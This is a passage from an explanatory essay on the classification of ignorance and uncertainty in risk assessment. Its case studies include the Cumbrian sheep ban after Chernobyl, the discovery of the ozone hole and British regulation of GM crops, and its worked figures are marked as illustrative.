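Each j is a stage of production, such as mining or smelting. Qⱼ is the stage's yearly output, Lⱼ is the working hours needed per unit of that output, and rⱼ is the deaths per hour worked. Multiplying these three gives the stage's yearly deaths. The last factor, aⱼ, is the share of the stage's yearly output that goes into one unit of the final product.

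Better statistics would improve the estimates of Q, L, r and a, but the analyst would still have to decide which stages to put in J. In the late 1970s the Canadian analyst Herbert Inhaber compared energy sources over their whole life cycles and found that solar and wind power were surprisingly dangerous. His critic John Holdren pointed out that Inhaber had assumed that dirty coal plants would supply the electricity when the sun and wind did not, which in effect made coal a stage of solar power.

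Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that, per unit of electricity, making and installing solar panels kills 2 workers and the coal back-up kills 8, each give or take 50%. The total is between 1 and 3 deaths without the coal and between 5 and 15 with it. More data would narrow each range but would not close the gap between them.

The back-up for solar power depends on what people decide to build, so Inhaber had not simply got a fact wrong either. Wynne concludes from this dispute that the more of a technology's life cycle an assessor includes, the more her result depends on future conditions that people can influence and are partly responsible for. A minister who reads that solar power is dangerous should also learn that it would be safer with storage instead of coal as the back-up, since she may be able to choose between them.

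### Is this just model uncertainty?

A statistician could object that she already has a name for all this. Model uncertainty is not knowing which of several descriptions of a system is correct. She can deal with it by giving each description, or model, a probability and averaging their results:

P(harm) = Σ P(Mₖ) × P(harm | Mₖ)

A dispute over a proposed pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley, from the Canadian Arctic to the United States, is a good test of Wynne's distinctions. Official rules limited construction to winter, when the tundra was frozen hard. Some scientists assumed that the builders would obey and estimated the damage accordingly. Others expected deadlines and huge investments to push the work into the summer, when it would do far more harm.

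The statistician could weight each outcome by its probability. If she thought the builders had a 60 per cent chance of working only in winter, and that the pipeline would ruin 10 hectares if they did and 100 if they did not, she would expect it to ruin 46 hectares (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100). This is more honest than assuming one outcome without saying so. The gas analysts could have weighted their competing models of a spreading cloud in the same way.

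Wynne begins to reply in the 1984 paper, saying that uncertainty over definitions surrounds the system instead of lying inside it. In the pipeline dispute, for example, the scientists also disagreed about whether to assess one pipeline or a whole corridor, including the roads, airfields and towns that some of them thought would inevitably follow. The statistician can estimate the probability that somebody will build a road, but cannot calculate whether the damage from that road should count against the pipeline, because this is a question about responsibility.

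The figure of 46 hectares also leaves out the regulator's ability to change the 60 per cent, which, unlike the chance of rain, would rise if she sent inspectors. A decision analyst would answer that the damage should then be estimated separately for each level of inspection. This is a good answer, but following it means stating the condition on which the result depends, which is what Wynne wanted analysts to do.

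Much of what Wynne calls indeterminacy is therefore model uncertainty that assessors have neglected but could treat with existing methods. Those methods do not settle what to count, and they do not cover conditions that the assessor has forgotten. A statistician can average only over the models she has thought of, so if she does not remember that a finding depends on the soil, she will not include a model with different soil.

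### Three weeks in June

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where farmers kept sheep. Scientists and political leaders first said the effects would be negligible. But on 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists confidently forecast that the ban would last about three weeks.

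When the three weeks were over, the government extended the restrictions indefinitely but began to let farmers sell contaminated sheep if they marked them. Buyers could move these sheep but not slaughter them until the contamination had fallen. Drawing on interviews with the hill farmers, Wynne reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that the restrictions covered over four thousand British farms at the time. Within three months the government reduced the number in Cumbria from about 500 to 150. Those 150 farms were still under restriction when he published, about six years into a ban that was forecast to last three weeks.

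The forecast was based on observations of alkaline clay soils. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plant roots cannot take it up. A lamb grazing on clay eats the caesium that fell on the grass, but the grass that grows afterwards is clean. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the roots take it up and the lamb eats it again with the new grass.

A simple equation shows why this makes such a difference. Let B be the amount of caesium in a lamb's body, I the amount that it eats each day, and k the share of B that its body gets rid of each day. Then:

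dB/dt = I − kB

On clay, the intake I soon falls to nearly zero, and B shrinks by the same proportion every day. If k is 0.07, an illustrative figure, the lamb loses half its caesium in ten days and has about 23 per cent left after three weeks. On peat, I stays above zero, so B moves towards I/k and stays there for as long as the grass is contaminated, and waiting does not help.

Other scientists had studied upland peat, but they had looked at physical matters such as erosion and how deep substances washed down, not at whether caesium stayed chemically mobile. The government's scientists took about two years to discover the mistake. They had correctly found that plants cannot take up caesium from alkaline clay soil, but they had applied this finding to hills where the soil was not alkaline clay.

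This did not depend on human behaviour, so the case illustrates forgotten conditions well but open chains hardly at all. It was also a case of ignorance, since the scientists did not know how caesium behaved in peat and did not realise that they needed to know. Yet the public heard a confident forecast with a number in it, which anyone using a scale from small to large uncertainty would have placed near the small end.

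Funtowicz and Ravetz would have had trouble with it for the same reason. In June 1986 the systems uncertainties looked low. So did the stakes for the farmers, because few if any hill lambs would be ready for sale before late August and a three-week ban would cost little. Both judgements came from the same mistaken forecast. Someone using their scheme could easily have left the matter to the government's scientists until July, when the forecast failed and the stakes became obvious.

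By late summer the hill farmers were running out of valley grass for their lambs. The price of marked sheep had collapsed, and lowland farmers bought them cheaply, kept them until they were clean and sold them at a profit. The scientists still expected the contamination to fall soon and advised the hill farmers to hold on to their animals. The contamination did not fall, and farmers who followed this advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

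### Did the scientists ignore a second group of experts?

The best-known challenge to Wynne's account comes from Collins and Evans (2002), two sociologists who admire the sheep study. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, they worry that their colleagues have become so good at criticising scientists' authority that they can no longer explain who should not take part in a technical decision. They propose asking who has relevant expertise, with or without a certificate. They distinguish "contributory expertise", which is enough to add to a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold a useful conversation with its specialists.

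Collins and Evans argue that the Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise in how sheep live on the hills and how rainwater behaves there, and on some points had more expertise than the ministry's scientists. They therefore dislike the phrase "lay expertise", since these farmers were experts who belonged to a small specialist group and did not represent the general public. In their view, the scientists should have learned enough about hill farming to absorb what the farmers knew. Failing that, the farmers could have used a go-between who spoke the scientists' language, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself.

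Wynne's own evidence supports part of this. The scientists tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would clean up the grazing. They spread it on the ground in different concentrations and fenced sheep into the plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Wynne himself writes that the farmers had "valid and useful specialist knowledge".

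But correcting the failed forecast required knowing that caesium stays mobile in acid peat, and nothing in Wynne's account suggests that the farmers knew this. They could have told the scientists that the soil was peaty, but that would have helped only if someone had realised that the soil mattered.

Collins and Evans also credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, because the Sellafield nuclear complex had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War. This is doubtful, because farmers could hardly have become expert in contamination that the authorities had concealed from them. A reactor at the site, then called Windscale, caught fire in 1957 and spread caesium over much the same hills. Wynne describes a good deal of secrecy about the fire and its effects, and their fuller extent became public only after 1987.

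Wynne answered Collins and Evans in *Seasick on the Third Wave* (2003) and returned to the dispute in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008), where he says that the extent of lay expertise was never his main concern. He accepts that scientists know more than other people about the technical questions in which they have trained. But he objects that institutions decide in advance which questions matter, and then treat anyone with a different question as having failed to understand the science. On this view, every citizen is entitled to help decide what a public issue is about, even though most citizens cannot help calculate the risk.

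Many of the Cumbrian farmers, for example, asked whether Sellafield had caused some of the contamination. One told Wynne that he was torn. His brother and several neighbours worked at the plant, and blaming it could harm people he cared about, but farmers he knew from further away were sure that it was partly responsible. He was trying to work out whom he could believe and how that would affect him, rather than claiming to be an expert on caesium.

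Collins and Evans answer part of this by separating citizens' political rights, which they accept, from the rights that come with expertise, so that both have a role. They would also say that where the caesium came from is a technical question. Wynne replies that the political and the technical cannot be neatly separated in practice. Somebody must decide to investigate Sellafield before specialists can measure anything, and when a scientific body decides, the public sees only "the science". His argument is convincing about the choice of questions, but it gives no reason to doubt Collins and Evans about the bentonite experiment, where everyone had the same question and the farmers knew more about the answer.

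Their worry about limits also remains, because an assessment could grow endlessly if any citizen may add a question. Wynne saw this difficulty in 1984, when he asked whether the risks of coal should include those of making the trucks at the mine. He remarked that such connections are limitless and paralysing once an analyst begins to follow them. By 2008 he had proposed a procedural rule that an institution may leave out a public concern if it gives reasons for which people can hold it to account. Under this rule, a gas analyst would still have to decide whether to count the ships, but if she left them out, she would have to say so and explain why.

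## How do later classifications of the unknown compare with these two?

Smithson sorted unknowns by whether a person is wrong about something, lacks information about it or ignores it. Wynne sorted them by what keeps a regulator from predicting harm. Other scholars used different criteria, starting with Robert Merton and Jerome Ravetz, and the rest wrote after 2000. Several of them use the word "ignorance", but hardly any two mean the same thing by it.

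### Unasked questions and man-made systems

Merton used the term "specified ignorance" for a gap in knowledge that somebody had turned into a research problem. An example is how much weedkiller gets through a torn glove in an hour, which a laboratory could start to study. A general admission that we don't know everything about spraying would not qualify. According to Wehling, Merton thought that specifying a gap takes theory and skill, and that researchers with different theories specify different gaps. His example was the study of deviant behaviour, where four schools of sociologists each had their own open questions. Each school also left gaps unspecified, perhaps because they looked unimportant, did not suit its methods or were unlikely to attract funding. Merton did not pursue these unspecified gaps, although they are more worrying for a risk assessor than the specified ones.

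Ravetz asked whether people had created the thing they did not know about. His "science-based" or "man-made" ignorance concerns systems in nature that exist only because of human activity. CFCs, which Wynne also uses as an example, are the standard case. Chemists first made these gases at the end of the 1920s and praised them for their stability, but in the stratosphere they break up and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Nobody needed to know about this reaction before CFCs existed.

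Ravetz also claimed that relevant ignorance grows even faster than knowledge. Nobody can measure either, but counting possible chemical interactions shows how he could be right. *Scientific Nonknowledge and Its Political Dynamics* (Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues, 2010) estimates that people have released about 100,000 chemicals into the environment. Since n substances form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, these make nearly five billion pairs, and one more substance would add another 100,000. Testing the new substance on its own would answer one question about it but leave those 100,000 possible interactions untested. Most of these pairs probably never meet, or do nothing when they do, so the count does not measure danger.

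Merton also thought that new knowledge brings new questions. But he meant questions that researchers have recognised, while Ravetz included effects that nobody suspects.

Two more recent research programmes are about power and motive. The historian Robert Proctor named agnotology, which was meant to cover every way people produce ignorance. Wehling complains that its researchers have mostly studied companies that deliberately spread doubt about established scientific findings. The sociologists David Hess and Scott Frickel use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civic groups want but nobody funds or finishes. It is usually a known unknown, because somebody has asked for it.

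### Following a gap over time

Gross (2007), in *The unknown in process*, objects that tree-like taxonomies leave out the connections between unknowns on different branches. His own scheme, which Smithson summarises, follows an unknown as people become aware of it.

The case of the contaminated sheep in Cumbria fits Gross's classification well. When the government's scientists made their three-week forecast, they did not know they were missing anything about the soil. Gross calls this "nescience". When the forecast failed, they knew there was something they did not understand, which he calls "ignorance". Once somebody asked how caesium behaves in peat, they had a question that tests could answer, which he calls "non-knowledge". Smithson notes that people can also skip the middle stage, and that the answers often raise new questions.

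Gross borrows the term "negative knowledge" from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina for gaps in knowledge that can never be closed. Smithson explains it as knowing what we cannot know. For example, he can never find out what his father would have thought of his choice of career, because his father died when Smithson was 11. Knorr-Cetina used the term more broadly, having watched high-energy physicists keep track of their mistakes, disturbances to their measurements and matters that did not interest them. A physicist who knows that her detector is unreliable at low energies has negative knowledge in this broader sense, even though she may be able to repair the detector.

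Gross's stages apply to one group of people at a time. For example, the farm workers' union knew that protective equipment was often broken while the pesticides committee still assumed proper use. Anyone who says a gap in knowledge has reached a certain stage therefore has to say for whom, as Smithson's definition of ignorance already requires.

Wehling described a gap by its position on three scales instead. Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific Cultures of Non-Knowledge in the Controversy over Genetically Modified Organisms (GMO)*, a paper he co-wrote, set them out as follows:

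- Awareness runs from gaps that people fully recognise to unknown unknowns.
- Intention runs from gaps that nobody meant to leave to things that people refuse to find out. In between are gaps due to lack of interest or to an inadequate routine.
- Permanence runs from what people do not know yet to what they can never know.

The intention scale improves on Smithson's division between being ignorant and ignoring, because many gaps in official assessments fall between the two. For example, officials who use the same test every year have not refused to learn about the hazards it misses, but they could have chosen a different one.

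People often disagree about where a gap lies on these scales. When no study has found harm from a genetically modified plant, supporters conclude that it is harmless, and opponents conclude that nobody knows where to look. Which reading is more reasonable depends on what the studies could have found, so Böschen and colleagues' description of the two as "equally reasonable" in their 2010 paper is too generous as a general rule. If a food makes one person in a thousand ill, a trial with 100 people would find no cases about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), so finding none is very weak evidence that the food is harmless. A trial with 3,000 people would miss the illness only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

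The opponents are right about harms that appear after a trial has ended. DES, a synthetic hormone, caused cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy 15 to 20 years earlier. A one-year trial would have missed these cancers no matter how many women took part.

### Outcomes and probabilities

Andy Stirling's scheme is the closest to Wynne's. His 2010 essay *Keep it complex* includes an "uncertainty matrix" of four conditions, which Scoones and Stirling (2020) also define in *The Politics of Uncertainty*. The conditions depend on whether an assessor's knowledge is problematic for the possible outcomes, for their probabilities, or for both. If it is problematic for neither, she faces risk in Knight's sense, and if it is problematic only for the probabilities, she faces what he called uncertainty. If people dispute what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm, she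 faces ambiguity. If her knowledge of both is problematic because she does not know what she does not know, she faces ignorance.

The matrix has no cell for indeterminacy, which Wynne treated as a separate category but Scoones and Stirling treat as a source of ignorance. In the hydrogen bus example, the engineers know that a valve may leak, but the chance depends on whether the town keeps paying for inspections. Stirling's terms class this as uncertainty, along with an earthquake whose probability nobody can estimate, even though the town can do something about the inspections. Stirling partly makes up for this loss by advising experts to state the assumptions behind each of their interpretations.

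The matrix also relies on the assessor to notice the problems in her own knowledge. The roulette player who has never heard of the 00 pocket would say that she knew all the outcomes and their probabilities, so she would put her situation in the risk cell.

The uncertainty cell covers very different amounts of knowledge. Ha-Duong (2012) distinguishes them in *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments* using the example of a bag of 100 marbles. If you know how many are black, you know the probability of drawing a black one. If you know only that between 30 and 50 are black, the probability is between 0.3 and 0.5. You may also know nothing about the proportions, or not even have a complete list of the colours, which Ha-Duong calls "incompleteness".

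These differences affect decisions. Suppose a $1 bet on black wins $4. If the probability of black is p, the average gain is 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1 dollars. With 30 to 50 black marbles, this is at least 50 cents, so the bet is good even though you don't know p exactly. With no information about the proportions, p could be below 0.2, in which case you would lose money on average.

Ha-Duong also covers taboos, conflicting values and the strategic use of information, which fit Smithson's idea that people create some of their ignorance. He found that the guidance for authors of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, mostly left these out.

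### Do different sciences miss different things?

The schemes so far classify gaps in knowledge. A group at the University of Augsburg in Germany instead studied whether each scientific discipline has its own way of dealing with what its scientists do not know, and called these ways "cultures of non-knowledge". Knorr-Cetina had already found that the physicists studied their errors, while molecular biologists usually responded to a failed experiment by varying the procedure until it worked, without finding out what had gone wrong.

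In a 2006 paper, Böschen and colleagues drew on 36 interviews in Germany, 15 of them with active scientists, to compare molecular biologists with ecologists in the dispute over genetically modified crops. The molecular biologists tried to control every condition in the laboratory and tended to treat a surprise as a loss of control. One recalled that his team had investigated why some herbicide-resistant plants died and made a major discovery. A colleague said this was unusual because a team that has promised to produce a vaccine in plants has to prioritize delivering it over explaining failures.

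The ecologists expected surprises and looked for them. One had searched a whole area for oilseed rape and the wild plants it can cross with, including places that did not seem worth searching, and found an unusually rich mixture in a city district. But another admitted that this approach is limited, because nobody can observe everything and what people choose to observe depends on what they expect.

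The 2010 paper added the dispute over mobile phones and a third culture, that of practising doctors, who start from the individual patient. The team interviewed 67 people from government, industry, campaign groups and public research. More than half of their arguments referred in some way to what nobody knew. In the crop dispute, industry mostly cited molecular biology and agricultural science, Greenpeace relied heavily on ecology, and neither drew on practising doctors.

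The cultures do not match the disciplines exactly. Greenpeace and the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, also found allies among molecular biologists who work on epigenetics, the study of how cells regulate their genes. These biologists stressed that this regulation is complex and that much about it remained uncertain.

In the phone dispute, the Swedish epidemiologist Lennart Hardell reported a correlation between long-term use and a type of brain tumour. His critics objected that there was no known mechanism and that he had relied too much on subgroups, such as people whose tumour was on the side where they held the phone. Böschen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different cultures, which they regard as equally valid in general.

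The cultures may explain why Hardell kept looking when others stopped, but they don't show whether he found anything. The objection about subgroups rests on arithmetic that an ecologist and a molecular biologist should both accept. If phones had no effect and a researcher tested 20 independent subgroups, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

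The Augsburg group's most practical contribution is "second-order indicators", which are signs that a product could do a lot of harm even if nobody can say what the harm would be. For chemicals, they take two indicators from the environmental chemist Martin Scheringer, how long a substance lasts and how far it spreads. CFCs would have done badly on both, and the stability that chemists admired would have counted against them. A German team applied similar criteria to genetically modified crops and concluded that growing modified rape in Germany was a bad idea but that maize seemed acceptable.

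The indicators measure how much exposure there could be, not whether that exposure is harmful. A long-lasting but harmless substance would score badly on them. They would have given little warning about DES, because it did not have to spread to harm the daughters of the women who took it.

European law also relies on observation. It requires companies to monitor modified crops after they go on sale, both for the harms named in the risk assessment and, through "general surveillance", for harms nobody foresaw. But Böschen and colleagues report continuing disputes about where to look, for how long, and what would count as unusual enough to investigate.

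### The same words with different meanings

Wynne uses "ignorance" for unknowns that people are unaware of, while Gross uses it for unknowns that they are aware of. Smithson uses it for both, and for mistakes. The Augsburg group avoided the word because it can suggest deliberately ignoring something, and chose "non-knowledge", which Gross had given a narrower meaning. Stirling (2018), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Studies*, prefers "incertitude" as the general term, so that "uncertainty" can keep its specialist meaning.

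| Scheme | What it sorts by | Closest in Smithson | Closest in Wynne | Word to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merton | Whether a gap has become a research problem | Absence that somebody has noticed | Uncertainty, in part | "Ignorance": recognised here, unrecognised in Wynne |
| Ravetz | Whether people created what they do not know about | Mostly absence | Mostly ignorance | "Ignorance": only about man-made systems here |
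| Gross | How aware people are of a gap, and whether they can close it | Nescience is meta-ignorance; negative knowledge overlaps with undecidability | Nescience is ignorance | "Ignorance": conscious here, unconscious in Wynne |
| Wehling | Awareness, intention and permanence | Meta-ignorance; error or irrelevance; undecidability | Ignorance, at one end of the awareness scale | "Non-knowledge": any absence of knowledge here, only closable gaps in Gross |
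| Stirling | Whether outcomes and probabilities are a problem | Uncertainty, absence and meta-ignorance | Risk and uncertainty match; ignorance takes in indeterminacy | "Uncertainty": excludes known probabilities here, includes them in Smithson |
| Ha-Duong | Whether probabilities are imprecise or the list is incomplete, and whether people caused the gap | Uncertainty, absence and taboo | Uncertainty and ignorance | "Incompleteness": an incomplete list here, any missing information in Smithson |

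### One pair of torn gloves

The unmeasured dose through torn gloves in the invented weedkiller assessment is a good test of these schemes. Suppose one assessor wondered about torn gloves but let the matter drop, and her colleagues never thought of them.

Smithson would classify this gap as both absence and untopicality. Wynne would call it indeterminacy, because the condition of the gloves depends on what employers spend. Merton would call it unspecified until somebody proposes a test, and Ravetz would call it man-made. Gross would say that the assessor who wondered has non-knowledge, since she knows what to measure, and that her colleagues are nescient. On Wehling's scales, the gap is partly recognised, results from routine rather than refusal, and is easy to close. In Stirling's matrix, the assessor who wondered faces uncertainty, because she knows that sprayers could be poisoned but not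 how likely this is. Her colleagues would say that they face an ordinary risk. Ha-Duong would let her give a range for the probability if she could defend one.

Most of these answers are compatible, but Wynne would dispute that the gap is easy to close. Let d₀ be the daily dose on a sprayer's skin with sound gloves, d₁ the dose with torn ones, and t the share of days on which the gloves are torn. The average dose is:

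D = (1 − t)d₀ + td₁

A laboratory can measure d₀ and d₁, but t depends on the employers. If d₀ is 2 milligrams and d₁ is 20, the average is 3.8 milligrams when gloves are torn one day in ten and 11 when they are torn every other day.

The equation also supports Gross's objection to tree-shaped taxonomies. The assessors estimated the average dose at 2 milligrams when it was 5. Smithson would classify that error separately as an inaccuracy, but gloves torn one day in six would account for all of it.

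Some of these schemes would be of little use to an assessor. Ravetz's question does not help her compare products, because all products are made by people. Gross's stages make little difference to a single report, since nobody can list their own nescience, but comparing two editions could show which gaps people had noticed between them.

The other schemes would change what she writes. Under Merton's, she would name the missing test instead of writing "data on exposure are limited." Under Stirling's, she would omit any single probability she had no basis for, and Ha-Duong's methods might give her a range instead. Under Wynne's, she would add that the figure of 2 milligrams holds only while the gloves are intact. Under Wehling's intention scale or Smithson's concept of untopicality, she would record that the assessors themselves had excluded misuse.

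## How do hazards come to be missing from an assessment?

Suppose a reviewer notices that the weedkiller assessment has no figure for torn gloves. She can't tell from the document why the figure is missing, and there are four possibilities:

- Nobody had thought of the hazard.
- Somebody had thought of it, but the assessors did not consult that person.
- It was outside the assessors' remit, meaning the questions that they had instructions to answer.
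- The assessors' method filtered it out, for example because the laboratory's standard test uses only new gloves.

Harremoës (2003), in *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making*, uses the term "communal ignorance" for when nobody knows. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a study of past environmental hazards, calls this "societal ignorance" and distinguishes it from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has the information but the decision-makers do not. More research might remedy societal ignorance, but institutional ignorance calls for better communication.

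Scholars of ignorance often cite chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a case in which nobody knew. This is true of only part of the story.

### CFCs before and after 1974

Companies began to mass-produce CFCs in the 1930s. According to Wehling, some risk assessment took place before then, while Wynne dates the assessment and approval of the gases to the 1960s. Both could be right, since a product used for decades may be assessed several times. On both accounts, the assessors did not consider the stratosphere. CFCs were inert near the ground and less hazardous in the usual ways than the substances they replaced.

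Wynne also reports that the British scientist James Lovelock saw "no conceivable environmental harm" in releasing CFCs, and dates this to 1979. If that date were right, Lovelock would have been dismissing a hazard that others had described, because chemists had by then been publicly discussing the threat to the ozone layer for five years. But people normally trace the remark to a paper that Lovelock published in *Nature* with Maggs and Wade, and *Occurrence of Some Chlorinated Aliphatic Hydrocarbons in the Environment* (Murray and Riley, 1973) already cites that paper. Wynne's date is therefore probably six years too late, and Lovelock was honestly reporting what a leading specialist could conceive of in 1973.

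In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed the chain reaction by which chlorine atoms (Cl) from CFCs destroy ozone (O₃). It has two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom used in the first, so the same atom can destroy one ozone molecule after another, and a small amount of chlorine can do a lot of damage.

Until 1974, ozone loss was a case of ignorance in Wynne's sense. As the European Environment Agency puts it, people were unaware of "the very possibility" of an ozone hole, not only of its likelihood. After 1974, ozone loss was a named hazard, and scientists could argue about how large it would be.

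*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), an account by two NASA scientists who worked on the satellite data, explains that researchers expected ozone loss to appear first about 40 kilometres up. There is little ozone at that height, so they expected the total amount above the ground to fall by only about 1 per cent per decade, averaged over the globe. They did not expect to detect such a change for at least ten years.

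In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a far larger ozone loss over their station at Halley. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 300 units would form a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. In October 1983, the reading at Halley had fallen below 200 units for the first time. At 1 per cent per decade, a fall from 300 to 200 would take about 400 years (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The comparison is rough because the forecast was a global average, but it shows why the finding was a shock.

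The ozone hole was a surprise within a known risk. Scientists had correctly identified the chemicals and the kind of harm, but they were wrong about its location, season and size. Bhartia and McPeters point out that plans to phase out CFCs had started before anybody discovered the hole, which could not have happened if the hazard had still been unknown.

Although this risk was known, nobody had foreseen the chemistry that makes the loss so severe over Antarctica. Farman's team suspected that the extreme cold contributed, and in 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the crucial reactions occur on the surfaces of clouds in the polar stratosphere. Other scientists blamed air currents or the solar cycle until an aircraft expedition in 1987 supplied strong evidence for chlorine. Whether a surprise falls within a known risk therefore depends on how broadly somebody has described the risk.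 "CFCs may damage the ozone layer" and "chemicals may damage the environment" both cover the hole, but the second would have been true in 1930 and too vague to help anyone decide what to measure.

### Did NASA's software hide the hole?

NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978, so people wondered why a small British team had found the ozone hole first. The usual explanation is that NASA's software had discarded the low readings as errors. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a teaching page for statisticians, notes that the story often serves as a warning about how to treat outliers. In Wynne's version, NASA at first denied Farman's findings, and had missed the hole because its programmers assumed that such large changes must be false data.

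Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, reports that the software flagged any ozone reading below 180 Dobson units. The instrument measured light, and the software calculated ozone by comparing that light with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. Those profiles ran from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably interpret a reading far outside that range. The programmers set the cut-off for this reason, not because they had decided that lower values were impossible. They had built the profiles from earlier measurements, so the software was least reliable where the atmosphere differed most from what scientists had already seen.

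The flagged readings stayed in the record, and people noticed them. According to Bhartia and McPeters, NASA's data processing was running about nine months late, so the team processed the October 1983 measurements in the middle of 1984. They found the anomaly within hours. They first suspected the satellite's instrument, which was well past its design lifetime, but soon ruled this out. They then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had recorded normal values, about twice as high as the satellite's. The station's values were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, but they did not report this until 1986.

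In October 1984, new data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite measurements. That December, the NASA team submitted a summary of its results to a conference in Prague, five months before Farman's paper appeared.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team's work, so their account needs independent support. Schmidt has posted a copy of the summary. In a British Library interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, Farman complained that NASA had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data while "no-one was looking at it", but he also said that NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985. So Wynne is right that there was a filter, but wrong that it made NASA miss the hole. There was also little time for a denial, since in August 1985 the team presented maps that confirmed Farman's findings.

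Poor communication did more to delay the discovery. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island to ask whether satellite data could confirm readings of around 200 units at Halley. Wallops measured ozone from balloons and rockets, while another centre, Goddard, managed the satellite instruments. The head of the balloon branch replied that he had passed the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that anybody at Goddard heard about it. Goddard had not yet processed the October data, so it could not have answered at once. But if the letter had reached Goddard, its scientists would have known about a second station, whose readings supported the satellite data, when they looked for ground measurements the following year.

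A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also seen low ozone values at the Syowa station in 1982. He reported them at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed. By then, scientists in three countries had evidence of the ozone hole, and each group lacked something another could have supplied.

### "Which unknowns?"

A narrow remit can exclude a hazard from an assessment even when the people who know about it are taking part. *Assessing the Three New Science & Society Commissions* (Rose, Rose and Ravetz, 2002) describes a 2002 conference at which the scientist Derek Burke recalled one such case. A British committee on novel foods had no authority to comment on the nutritional effects of mixing sugar into a bran product, though its members presumably knew what those effects were.

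British regulators of genetically modified crops had a similar difficulty with unknown unknowns. The Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE) advised ministers on releasing modified organisms. In 1999, a minister told Parliament that the government would also set up two commissions to take a more strategic view of biotechnology. One was the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC), whose twenty members had varied backgrounds and could discuss ethics and social acceptability.

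The two bodies met in public in London in 2001. According to Wynne's slides, someone from the AEBC asked the chair of ACRE whether people could reasonably worry about unknown unknowns in modified plants. The chair asked, "Which unknowns?" The questioner replied that nobody could specify them in advance, and that people had to rely on their experience with other technologies. The chair said he could not respond without a clear indication of what the unknowns were. The questioner then asked whether ACRE should at least warn ministers that there might be unknown unknowns it could not address. The chair refused, saying that scientists have to be specific and cannot act on "imaginings from some fevered brow". This is a critic's record, as Wynne presents the exchange as evidence that some senior scientists misunderstand ignorance.

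The chair's position is more reasonable than his language. A committee can test whether a modified plant crosses with its wild relatives, but it cannot test for a harm that nobody has described. As with the invented weedkiller, a warning that applies to every product would not help ministers choose between them. If an unspecified worry were enough to block a release, opponents could block any release.

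But the AEBC's questioner ended by asking whether ministers should know what ACRE's advice did not cover. He had not asked the chair to block anything or even to estimate a risk. "We have assessed only the hazards we could name" is a specific statement that the chair could have checked, and it would matter to a minister who thought that "no identified risk" meant "no risk". The appeal to experience was also evidence of a kind, because anybody who knows about CFCs has some reason to expect surprises from a new technology, although experience with refrigerants is a poor guide to how many surprises maize will produce.

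In *See-through Science*, a pamphlet on public involvement in research, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) argue that political institutions can address only the questions they already know how to ask. They cite research at Lancaster University that compared attitudes to genetically modified crops and information technology. Policymakers tended to ask what the risks were. Members of the public also asked what unexpected effects might occur, who would be responsible for dealing with them, and whether those people could be trusted.

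A government can answer these last two questions even if nobody can name the surprise. It can say who will monitor the fields, who has the power to withdraw a crop and who will pay for any damage. People who wanted something added to scientific advice were, in effect, asking ACRE's chair about these questions, but he treated the request as a badly specified scientific question. The AEBC was free to discuss them, but it advised on gaps in regulation and did not judge individual releases. A decision on a particular crop could therefore easily go ahead without anyone having to answer them.

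### The missing branches of a fault tree

A method can also lead people to overlook a hazard they already know about. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. Each diagram sorted these into four to eight branches, and participants judged how much each branch contributed. The researchers varied which branches they left out, how much detail they gave and whether they presented one branch as two.

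Leaving out branches should have had a large effect on the catch-all, "all other problems". Suppose that people who see a complete tree give the battery a 25 per cent share of failures, the ignition 20 per cent and all other problems 10 per cent. If another group sees a tree without the battery and the ignition, a flat battery now belongs under "all other problems", and so does a faulty ignition. The catch-all should rise to 55 per cent. In general, if q is the probability of the catch-all in the full tree and p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the missing branches, it should become:

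q′ = q + p₁ + … + pₖ

The figures in this example are invented, but the rule holds for any tree. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people did not follow it. They were "quite insensitive" to what was missing, so they moved too little of the missing branches' probability to the catch-all and too much to the branches they could still see. Adding detail made only a small difference. People judged a branch more important when it was split in two, although the causes were the same.

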